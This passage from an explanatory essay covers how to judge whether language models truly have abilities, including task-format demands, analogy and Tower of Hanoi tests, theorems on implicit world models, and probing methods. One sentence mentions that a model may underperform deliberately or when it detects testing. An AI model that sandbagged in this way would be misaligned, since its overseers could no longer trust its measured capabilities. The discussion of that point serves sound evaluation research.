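| New items matched to old ones | Memorised answers | A rule that works only for this kind of item |
| Altered names, numbers or wording | Dependence on familiar details | A memorised method for each type of problem |
| Counterfactual task | A method that fits only the usual version | A separate skill learned from examples of the altered version |
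| Shortcut-only baseline | One known clue produces the score | A clue the baseline does not use |
| Transfer to another format | A skill tied to one format | Separate skills for the two formats |
| Error signature | A mechanism that predicts particular mistakes | Another mechanism that predicts the same results |
| True-belief controls | Fixed rules such as repeating the label | Detailed rules about what characters see and say |
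| Games against adaptive opponents | Fixed habits | Predicting moves without representing beliefs |

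## Does a failed test show that the ability is missing?

A model that fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or it may have the ability but be unable to do something else the test requires. Psychologists call such an extra requirement an auxiliary task demand.

Suppose a test of addition requires answers in Roman numerals. A model that can add finds the right total 95% of the time, and one that can't finds it 5% of the time, but both write only a fifth of their totals correctly in Roman numerals. The first then gets 81% of the questions wrong, and the second gets 99% wrong. The model that can't add is therefore only 1.2 times as likely to give a wrong answer as the model that can, compared with 19 times if the test had used ordinary digits. The model that can add is still 19 times as likely to give a right answer. Auxiliary demands like the Roman numerals therefore weaken the evidence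 from failures, much as shortcuts do for successes.

### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that when researchers distinguish between competence and performance in language models, they warn that a model may pass a test without having the ability, but seldom consider that it may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without good reason.

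Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. One, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. The model may have the ability but fail because of the test's other demands or because it has too little computation. Their example of too little computation is Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". After a few rounds of processing, the model preferred "jars". After more rounds, it preferred "glow sticks", which is correct. Competing mechanisms can also hide an ability. In the addition network, memorised answers outweighed the general procedure until late in training.

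The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's successful method because people use a different one. Unlike anthropofabulation, it doesn't depend on an exaggerated view of human thought. A network that reliably adds with the clock algorithm can add, even though few people would add by trigonometry. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, describe a similar mistake in vision research, which is to assume that a mechanism sufficient for a task is also necessary. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, but Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary.

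One can reject chauvinism without accepting every method. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a lookup table would not count as competence at addition, because it can't handle new sums. The method also matters if the claim is that a model thinks as people do, as was claimed of Centaur.

### How the format of a test hides ability

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should also distinguish competence from performance when they compare people with machines. A difference in scores is evidence of a difference in ability only if the people and machines faced similar demands.

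Research on nested grammar shows how easily test demands can differ between people and language models. In "The dogs that the man who the girls know feeds are hungry", "feeds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "dogs", although other nouns come in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences like this better than models did. But according to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When Lampinen made up for this in 2023 by adding a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something about the task, but people's training did that too. The original gap was therefore poor evidence that people are better at handling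 nested grammar.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the extra demands of a test format are a bigger problem for weaker models. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, easier and harder formats of the same tasks. One task used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easier format, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences. In the harder one, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and had it answer 1 or 2, so it also had to interpret the question and match a number to a sentence.

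| Task | More demanding format | Less demanding format | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | Answer a question about two sentences | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Predicting a word | Answer a question about the next word | Measure the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Completing number patterns | Write the answer | Choose from a list | Yes (p = 0.009) |
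| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the right and the tempting answer | Not reliably |

Here p is the probability of seeing a pattern this strong by chance if model size made no difference to the gap. On the grammar task, the models from two of the five families did barely better than guessing when asked the question, though they often assigned the right sentence a higher probability. Someone who had only asked the question would have concluded that these models knew almost no grammar.

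The result for number patterns is less convincing, because a model that chooses from a list can guess. With four options, a model that knows 5% of the answers would get about 29% right by choosing and 5% by writing the answer. One that knows 80% would get 85% and 80%. Guessing alone would therefore produce a gap that shrinks as knowledge grows, even if the model could write every answer it knows. The grammar result doesn't have this problem, since guessing gets half the pairs right in either format.

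Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of one model. The probability it gave to the right next word levelled off early in training, but its answers to the question about the next word kept improving. The point in training at which a model seems to acquire an ability can therefore depend on the format of the test.

These models are small and old, but current models' scores also depend on how they are tested. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied greatly with the harness.

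### When is an excuse legitimate?

Someone who claims that a model has an ability can always explain a failed test by suggesting that the question was confusing or that the model needed longer to think. If they excuse every failure this way, they treat failure as equally likely with or without the ability, so no result can count against the claim.

Researchers can legitimately blame a model's failure on an extra demand of the test if they name the demand in advance, can remove it, and find that removing it restores performance. Naming it in advance matters because it's easy to find some format in which a model happens to do better. Intuition is also an unreliable guide to which formats are demanding. Hu and Frank expected models to do better at choosing answers than at writing them, but they cite a study by West and colleagues that found the opposite on other tasks.

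After we remove a demand from a test, the test must still require the ability. A model that never carries would do much better if we removed every sum that needs a carry, but this wouldn't show that it can add, because carrying is part of addition, unlike writing Roman numerals. Hu and Frank similarly distinguish making a sum harder, for example by using larger numbers, from turning it into a word problem, which adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

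A model may also score below its ability because it detects that it is being tested or because its developers trained it to underperform, so a low score does not establish the upper limit of its ability.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter-string problems like this one. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

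Critics suspected that the model relied on similar material in its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 on letter strings in a shuffled alphabet, and it did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave similar tasks to more than 250 people and three GPT models. Some alphabets had up to 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar ones. People scored only 26% on the most complex problems, so those results are weak evidence of how people and models differ.

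Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the obstacle was counting. To move a letter two places forward in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to find the letter's position, and language models of the time were bad at counting items in a list. The researchers therefore let GPT-4 write and run code. It then got 70 of 120 problems right, which was not significantly different from people's performance, whereas without code it did significantly worse.

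Counting positions is plausibly an auxiliary demand, because a model could see that the last letter moves forward two places without being able to work out which letter that is. But Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. They told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could also reason at length. A test with long reasoning and no code would have separated the two effects. Their results do include some evidence that counting was a problem. On ten problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 got nine wrong after failing to use code to find the step, and got the tenth right after using it.

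When Lewis and Mitchell asked models for the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, the models usually answered correctly. This weakens the counting explanation for simple steps, though the models may have been less accurate at the same step in the middle of a longer problem.

In a different task, Lewis and Mitchell used grids of digits with one digit missing, such as a grid in which each row repeats a single digit. When they moved the gap from the last position to a random one, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Counting letters also can't explain this drop, and GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine trials of a separate check.

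A defender could argue that moving the gap away from the end adds another auxiliary demand. When the gap is at the end, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what language models learn to produce. Performance does recover when the gap is moved back to the end, but it would also recover in a model that could only continue patterns and did not grasp the relations in the grid. If the added demand explains the failure, the failure does not settle whether the model has the ability, and researchers still have to rule out a shortcut in the less demanding test.

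The evidence supports the limited conclusion that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less robust than people on simple analogies when they had to answer immediately. Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason before answering, which they left for later work. One such model, o1, did far better than GPT-4 on the rare versions of tasks described earlier, so we can't assume the older results hold for newer models.

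### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made the broader claim that models trained to reason had not developed reasoning that generalises. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached this difficulty, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were far from their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

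Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. His clearest point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple have since removed the impossible puzzles, but they point out that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

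Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve a puzzle with about 12 disks. He acknowledged that the models failed on puzzles well below this size, and suggested that they stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. This could explain unfinished answers, but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. In a similar example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model without extended reasoning tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3 at move 23 of 127.

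In a preliminary test, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. Writing a program avoids a long answer, but it also avoids carrying out the moves, which was part of what Apple was testing. The program is also so well known that a model could have memorised it. Success on this test is some evidence that a model knows a method, but not that it can follow the method for hundreds of steps.

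Occasional slips are a better explanation of the collapse than Lawsen's token limit. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, whatever the size of the tower, its chance of a perfect solution falls quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The share of perfect solutions can collapse without a sudden loss of ability. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. The model still collapsed at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, where it had solved 18% of puzzles with random choice. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model can make slips without it.

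In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two of the suspected obstacles removed. They asked it for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks, which is strong evidence against answer length as the explanation. When they restricted River Crossing to solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

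The puzzle with 100 pairs can be solved by repeating a simple routine. The boat held four, so one pair could stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, for a total of 197 crossings. Gemini's success still shows that it could produce a very long series of correct moves, so the number of moves alone is unlikely to explain its failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

The re-test therefore supports Lawsen's objection about impossible puzzles but not his objection about length. It doesn't show whether Gemini lacked a general method for the Tower of Hanoi or had one and applied it unreliably, because a single wrong move still made an attempt fail. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by returning the model to a correct position after each error and scoring every move. A model with a general method should then choose the right move at nearly every position, including those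 that rarely appear in text, while one that had memorised familiar sequences should do much worse at the rare positions.

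## When does behaviour imply an internal model of the world?

Someone who can drive between any two addresses in a city, whichever roads are closed, must know a great deal about its streets. If a machine could do the same, an observer might conclude that it had a world model. A world model is information inside a system about the states of its environment and how they change, though researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict the effects of actions. A policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, can also contain a world model implicitly. The best argument for inferring a world model from behaviour concerns these implicit models.

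### What success at many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's internal workings or training.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. Given the same history and goal, it always chooses the same action. Recovering a world model means estimating the transition probabilities.

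A goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the same δ holds for every goal up to depth n.

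### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot stands in front of a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer wants to find this number without watching the door. The observer asks the robot to press a red or green button and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed green and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so only its choice of button affects its chance of success.

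| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The observer repeats the question for each k and notes where the choice switches from green to red. Here it switches at 3, and dividing by the 10 pushes gives 0.3. The observer doesn't need to see the robot push the door, because the first button press shows which outcome the robot's policy favours.

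With ten pushes, the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More pushes narrow this range, and a higher failure rate widens it. A robot with a δ of 0.5 may press the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half the better one's, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

Each push adds two sub-goals, pushing the closed door and getting the right result, and the button adds one more. N pushes therefore make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

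√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table gives this limit for a δ of 0.1.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Pushes | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 250 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 501 | 250 | 0.007 |

For a door that opens on 1% of pushes, the error at depth 51 can be twice that probability. The door has a 78% chance of staying shut for all 25 pushes, so red is the better button for every k, as it would be if the door were locked. Even a perfect agent's choices at this depth don't distinguish this door from a locked one. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned about rare events.

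Older results with similar aims establish less. According to Richens and colleagues, the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller's actions follow a fixed rule. A controller that always does the same thing also meets that condition, yet people often cite the theorem as proof that a good controller must be a model of what it controls. Savage's theorem on rational choice lets an observer assign beliefs to an agent whose choices are consistent, but those beliefs may be false. The either-or questions recover the environment's real probabilities, because the agent can do well at the goals only if its choices reflect those probabilities.

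### What the experiments found

Few real agents would keep their failure rate under the same limit for every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent breaks this assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Agents trained on longer records were more capable, but every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

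A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent became able to handle deeper goals, matching the rate in the theorem. This suggests good average performance may be enough in practice. But the environment was tiny, and a low average can hide large errors about a few transitions.

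### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem provides no useful limit when n is 1. Richens and colleagues show separately that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, even though we can infer nothing definite about any transition probability from its choices. For example, if one lever opens a door 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, an agent that needs the door open at once only has to know which lever is better. It should pull the same lever if the figures are 90% and 10%.

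Deeper goals require more knowledge because the agent has to compare combinations of events. To choose between "at most three openings in ten" and "more than three", the robot has to know more than which lever works better.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

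For an agent that chooses partly at random, the observer looks at which button it is more likely to press. This works only if δ is below 0.5. A robot that tossed a coin between red and green would achieve every either-or goal half the time, so its failure rate would never exceed 0.5, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The error limit is also larger for these agents. With 25 pushes, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

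Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't see everything, and even when every state looks the same to it. Such an agent can't tell whether the door has opened, but the goals have no time limit, so it can move at random until it has pushed the door often enough. As before, only the choice of button requires knowledge. An agent that reliably chooses well must have information about P in its policy, although it could not have got it from its own observations.

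Cifuentes points out that this result depends on the goals being about the true state of the world. If they were about what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could achieve them perfectly without knowing any transition probability. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long. The extension shows what an agent with limited senses would need to know to succeed at these goals, but the agent may have no way to learn it.

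The original theorem assumes that the agent is competent at goals built from large numbers of alternatives. "At most three openings in ten pushes", for example, covers 176 sequences of results. Cifuentes's result requires competence only at goals with two alternatives, such as "either press red and the door opens on the next push, or press green and the door stays shut r times in a row". If P is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 34% and of four is 24%, so the robot should press green when r is 3 and red when r is 4. From those two choices, an observer can infer that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

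### When two histories lead to the same place

Experiments on models trained to predict sequences have given much less encouraging results. Suppose two taxis take different routes to the same street corner. From there, exactly the same onward routes are possible for both. More generally, two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. If two histories lead to different states, some continuation must be possible after one but not the other, since otherwise there would be no reason to treat the states as different. (Computer scientists know this as the Myhill–Nerode theorem.)

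Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this principle into tests for environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether a model's next move was legal, but a model can do well on that check without any information about the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever is on the board, can suggest an illegal move only when a column is full. With 1,000 rows, its suggestions are legal in more than 99% of states.

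Longer continuations can expose a model's failure to distinguish boards that allow the same next move. In Connect Four, if a column has room for three more disks on one board and four on another, a disk can be dropped there next on either board, but only the second board has room for four. One test therefore finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one move history but not the other, and compares them with those the model accepts.

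They use two tests. The compression test takes pairs of histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model wrongly accepts a continuation after only one of them. The distinction test takes pairs that lead to different states. It measures recall, the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the model's differences that are real. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board has a recall of zero for every pair. Both tests need only the model's output probabilities, though the researchers have to choose the probability above which a move counts as accepted.

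Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, where the street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. They usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But they did badly on the new tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' output had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

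A model with a perfect map that made occasional slips would also fail some of these tests, and a reconstruction could turn the slips into imaginary streets. The models' response to detours is better evidence against a coherent map. When the researchers forced the models off their chosen route, they could no longer reliably find a way to the destination. A driver with a reliable map would plan a new route from wherever the detour ended.

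### What a model learns from a few new examples

A model's answers on its usual task may also not show how it would handle a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this with an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a model on a few examples of a new task in which the right answer depends only on the state, then look at how the model extends the pattern to other inputs. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one doesn't read the model's activations.

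In one of their environments, a walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2. The researchers assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random and fine-tune the model on some labelled sequences. A model that has learned to track the position should give these two sequences the same label, even if it has seen a label for only one of them.

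Write m(x) for the label the fine-tuned model gives to sequence x. Averaged over many randomly labelled tasks, the two measures are

respecting states = Pr[m(x) = m(x′), if x and x′ lead to the same state]

distinguishing states = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′), if x and x′ lead to different states]

A model that gives every input the same label treats inputs from the same state alike but doesn't distinguish different states, so both measures are necessary. With random labels, two different states get the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw distinguishing value of about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues report their results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

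They also tested Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Before the new tasks, they had trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in each environment. The table compares these networks with otherwise identical ones trained only on the new tasks.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
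|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The LSTM and Mamba are alternatives to the transformer that carry a running summary of the sequence forward. All the trained networks suggested a legal move 100% of the time on the line and about 90% of the time in Othello. The LSTM had learned to use position on the line much better than the transformer had, but these scores did not show the difference. In Othello, training did not make the transformer any better at treating different move sequences that lead to the same board alike. Training also made all the networks more likely to give different boards the same label.

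A plausible reason is that many different Othello boards allow the same next moves, and a network trained to predict moves needs only enough information to work out which are legal. The researchers found that the networks were more likely to treat two boards as equivalent when both allowed the same moves. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to reproduce the board. It often got the board wrong, but its wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

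The result shows that such models don't readily use the Othello board as a whole when they learn something new, even though probes can still read much of the board from their activations. Networks that scored better on the two measures also learned other tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which player had more discs.

### Kepler or Newton?

Vafa and colleagues' most striking example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The force between a planet and the sun is proportional to

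m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, in systems it had not seen before.

They then fine-tuned it to predict forces. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 other systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. None was close to Newton's, and three didn't include distance. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

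These results show that the transformer didn't apply one correct law throughout, but not that it used five strange laws of gravity, because a formula search will return something even if the predictions are mostly noise. The comparison is also somewhat unfair. The comparison system received the planets' masses, while the transformer had to infer them from the planets' paths, which a light planet's mass hardly affects. This can't easily explain the poor results for our own solar system, though, because the known forces there would have helped to fill in the missing masses.

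Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The model started training with no information that neighbouring intervals were close together, and it never fully learned this. A simple probe of the tokens recovered only about 86% of the variation in their true positions. In the model's internal representation, a circular orbit became four blurry clouds, which would make distances hard to calculate.

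Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up when a model continued an orbit from its own predictions. The models then predicted orbits well, but the quantities they represented most clearly depended on how many past positions a model could use (its context length).

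| Past positions available | Probe accuracy for force | Probe accuracy for the ellipse | Error in long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

Here 1 means that the probe recovers the quantity perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

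The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. With only two positions, a model can't smooth out errors by fitting a curve to a long history. With 100 positions, fitting an ellipse works better, so the model that resembles Kepler predicts more accurately. Someone who chose the more accurate model would therefore pick the one that represents force less clearly.

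The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to calculate gravitational force, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Liu and colleagues used a simpler task, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass. They searched for force with probes and didn't fine-tune their models to predict it, so we don't know whether the model with a short context would pass the inductive bias probe. Their probes show which quantities are easiest to read, and the "Kepler" and "Newton" models differ partly in how they arrange the same information. When the sun's mass is fixed, two successive positions determine the whole ellipse, so either model could in principle calculate what the other represents.

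Changing the task could help to distinguish the two models by their behaviour. If something suddenly pushed a planet halfway through its orbit, Newton's method could predict the new path from only two positions after the push, but a model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would make mistakes for much longer. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

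### Why the positive and negative results don't conflict

The models in Vafa and colleagues' experiments were excellent at the one task they had been trained for, predicting what comes next. Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes competence at many goals, including strange ones that nobody would normally set. Accurate prediction on one task is much weaker evidence of a world model than this broad competence, because a system can also achieve it with any of many incorrect or incomplete world models.

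On the Manhattan street map, every transition probability is 0 or 1, because turning north at a given corner either leads to a particular next corner or doesn't. The factor P(1 − P) in the error limit is therefore zero. An observer could then recover every street without error from the policy of any agent whose failure rate on the theorem's goals was below 1. So an agent whose choices imply a street that doesn't exist must fail completely at some achievable goal. The taxi models' trouble with detours is the sort of failure we should expect.

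Finding a route to a single destination counts as only one sub-goal, however many turns the route takes, so it is a less demanding test than it seems. The main theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, and the result about immediate goals covers only what the agent must achieve with its next action. Neither result establishes how much of a map an agent needs to find its way to one place at a time. Adding stops in a fixed order, closed roads and choices between routes would bring the test closer to the theorem's conditions.

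### What the theorem can't show about a real system

No finite set of tests can confirm that a system stays within a given failure rate on every goal. If an agent passes 300 randomly chosen goals, we can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of such goals, but the theorem applies only if the limit holds for every goal. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals for each transition, and in a tiny environment someone could test them all. But the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, so to calculate it for the door, the tester would already need to know how often the door opens, which is what the procedure was meant to find out.

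Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that always makes the same choice in the same state can't stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals become deeper without limit. Such an agent therefore can't reach perfect accuracy by keeping δ fixed while n grows. However, the proof covers only agents that don't remember what they have already done, and the original theorem needs the failure rate to hold only up to one chosen depth.

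Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success depends only on that transition. If the agent stays within a failure rate δ below 0.5 on those goals, the error after n attempts is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a δ of 0.1 and a P of 0.5, this gives about 0.055 after 25 attempts, roughly half the limit in the original theorem. After 250 attempts it is still about 0.034, because the second part doesn't shrink with more attempts. This approach suits real agents better, since an agent may know the important parts of its environment well and be wrong about the rest. However, the procedure certifies a transition only by checking the agent's choices against the transition's true probability, which someone must already know.

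These results are also hard to apply to a language model that answers questions about the everyday world. Someone would first have to list the states of that world and the actions available in each, but a conversation about politics has no clear set of states, unlike a street network or a board game. They would then have to show that the model reliably pursues goals in that world.

When the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, as Richens and colleagues say themselves. It doesn't show that the agent stores the transition probabilities or uses them to plan. The robot at the sticky door might just have a list of instructions to press green for k up to 2 and red from 3 upwards. An observer could recover 0.3 from this list, even though the robot has no separate estimate of how often the door opens and never calculates with one. Of the conditions for representation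 set out earlier, the theorem establishes that the information is present. It leaves open whether any internal state stands for the probability and guides the robot's choices because it does.

The recovered model can also leave out some causal relationships. If two things in the environment always change together, the transition probabilities may be the same whichever one causes the other. An agent could then achieve every goal in its present environment without learning which is the cause, but it might fail if someone changed one of them independently.

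A change in the environment could also show how the robot organises what it has learned. Suppose someone oils the door so that it opens on 60% of pushes, and the robot learns this from a few dozen pushes. If the robot keeps a single estimate of how often the door opens, and all its plans depend on it, the robot could revise that estimate and immediately choose better in every task that involves the door. If it has only separate instructions for each task, it would have to relearn them one by one.

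## What does looking inside the model add?

A researcher with access to the workings of the robot at the sticky door could look for a state that tracks how often the door opens, change that state, and see whether the robot's choices change to match.

### From right answers to internal causes

The same steps apply to addition. Suppose a model gets many new sums right, and someone claims it stores the carried digit in an internal state.

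| Evidence | Rival explanation it removes | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to new sums | A table of memorised sums | A procedure with no state for the carried digit |
| A probe reads the carried digit from the activations | The activations hold no readable information about carrying | The information is there, but the model doesn't use it |
| Changing the state changes the answer as predicted | The information is an unused by-product | The state stands for something that usually accompanies carrying |

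The prediction in the last row has to be specific. If researchers switch the state from "no carry" to "carry", the answer to 42 + 31 should change from 73 to 83. If the model answers 12 instead, the switch may only have damaged it.

### When the probe does the work

A simple probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations h and turns it into a probability:

P(carry) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers record the activations for thousands of sums whose carried digit they know. They adjust w and b until the probe's predictions fit those digits, then test the probe on other sums. The model's own weights stay fixed.

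A probe can succeed because it has learned to compute the answer itself. Suppose a network has copied the units digits of the two numbers being added into two activations, h₁ and h₂, and has done no arithmetic. A probe can do the addition by calculating h₁ + h₂ − 9.5, which is positive exactly when the sum needs a carry. Any network that retains its whole input has complete information about the carried digit, so finding that information is weak evidence that the network computed it.

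John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control tasks keep the inputs but replace the real labels with random ones. For parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang subtract one accuracy from the other:

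selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

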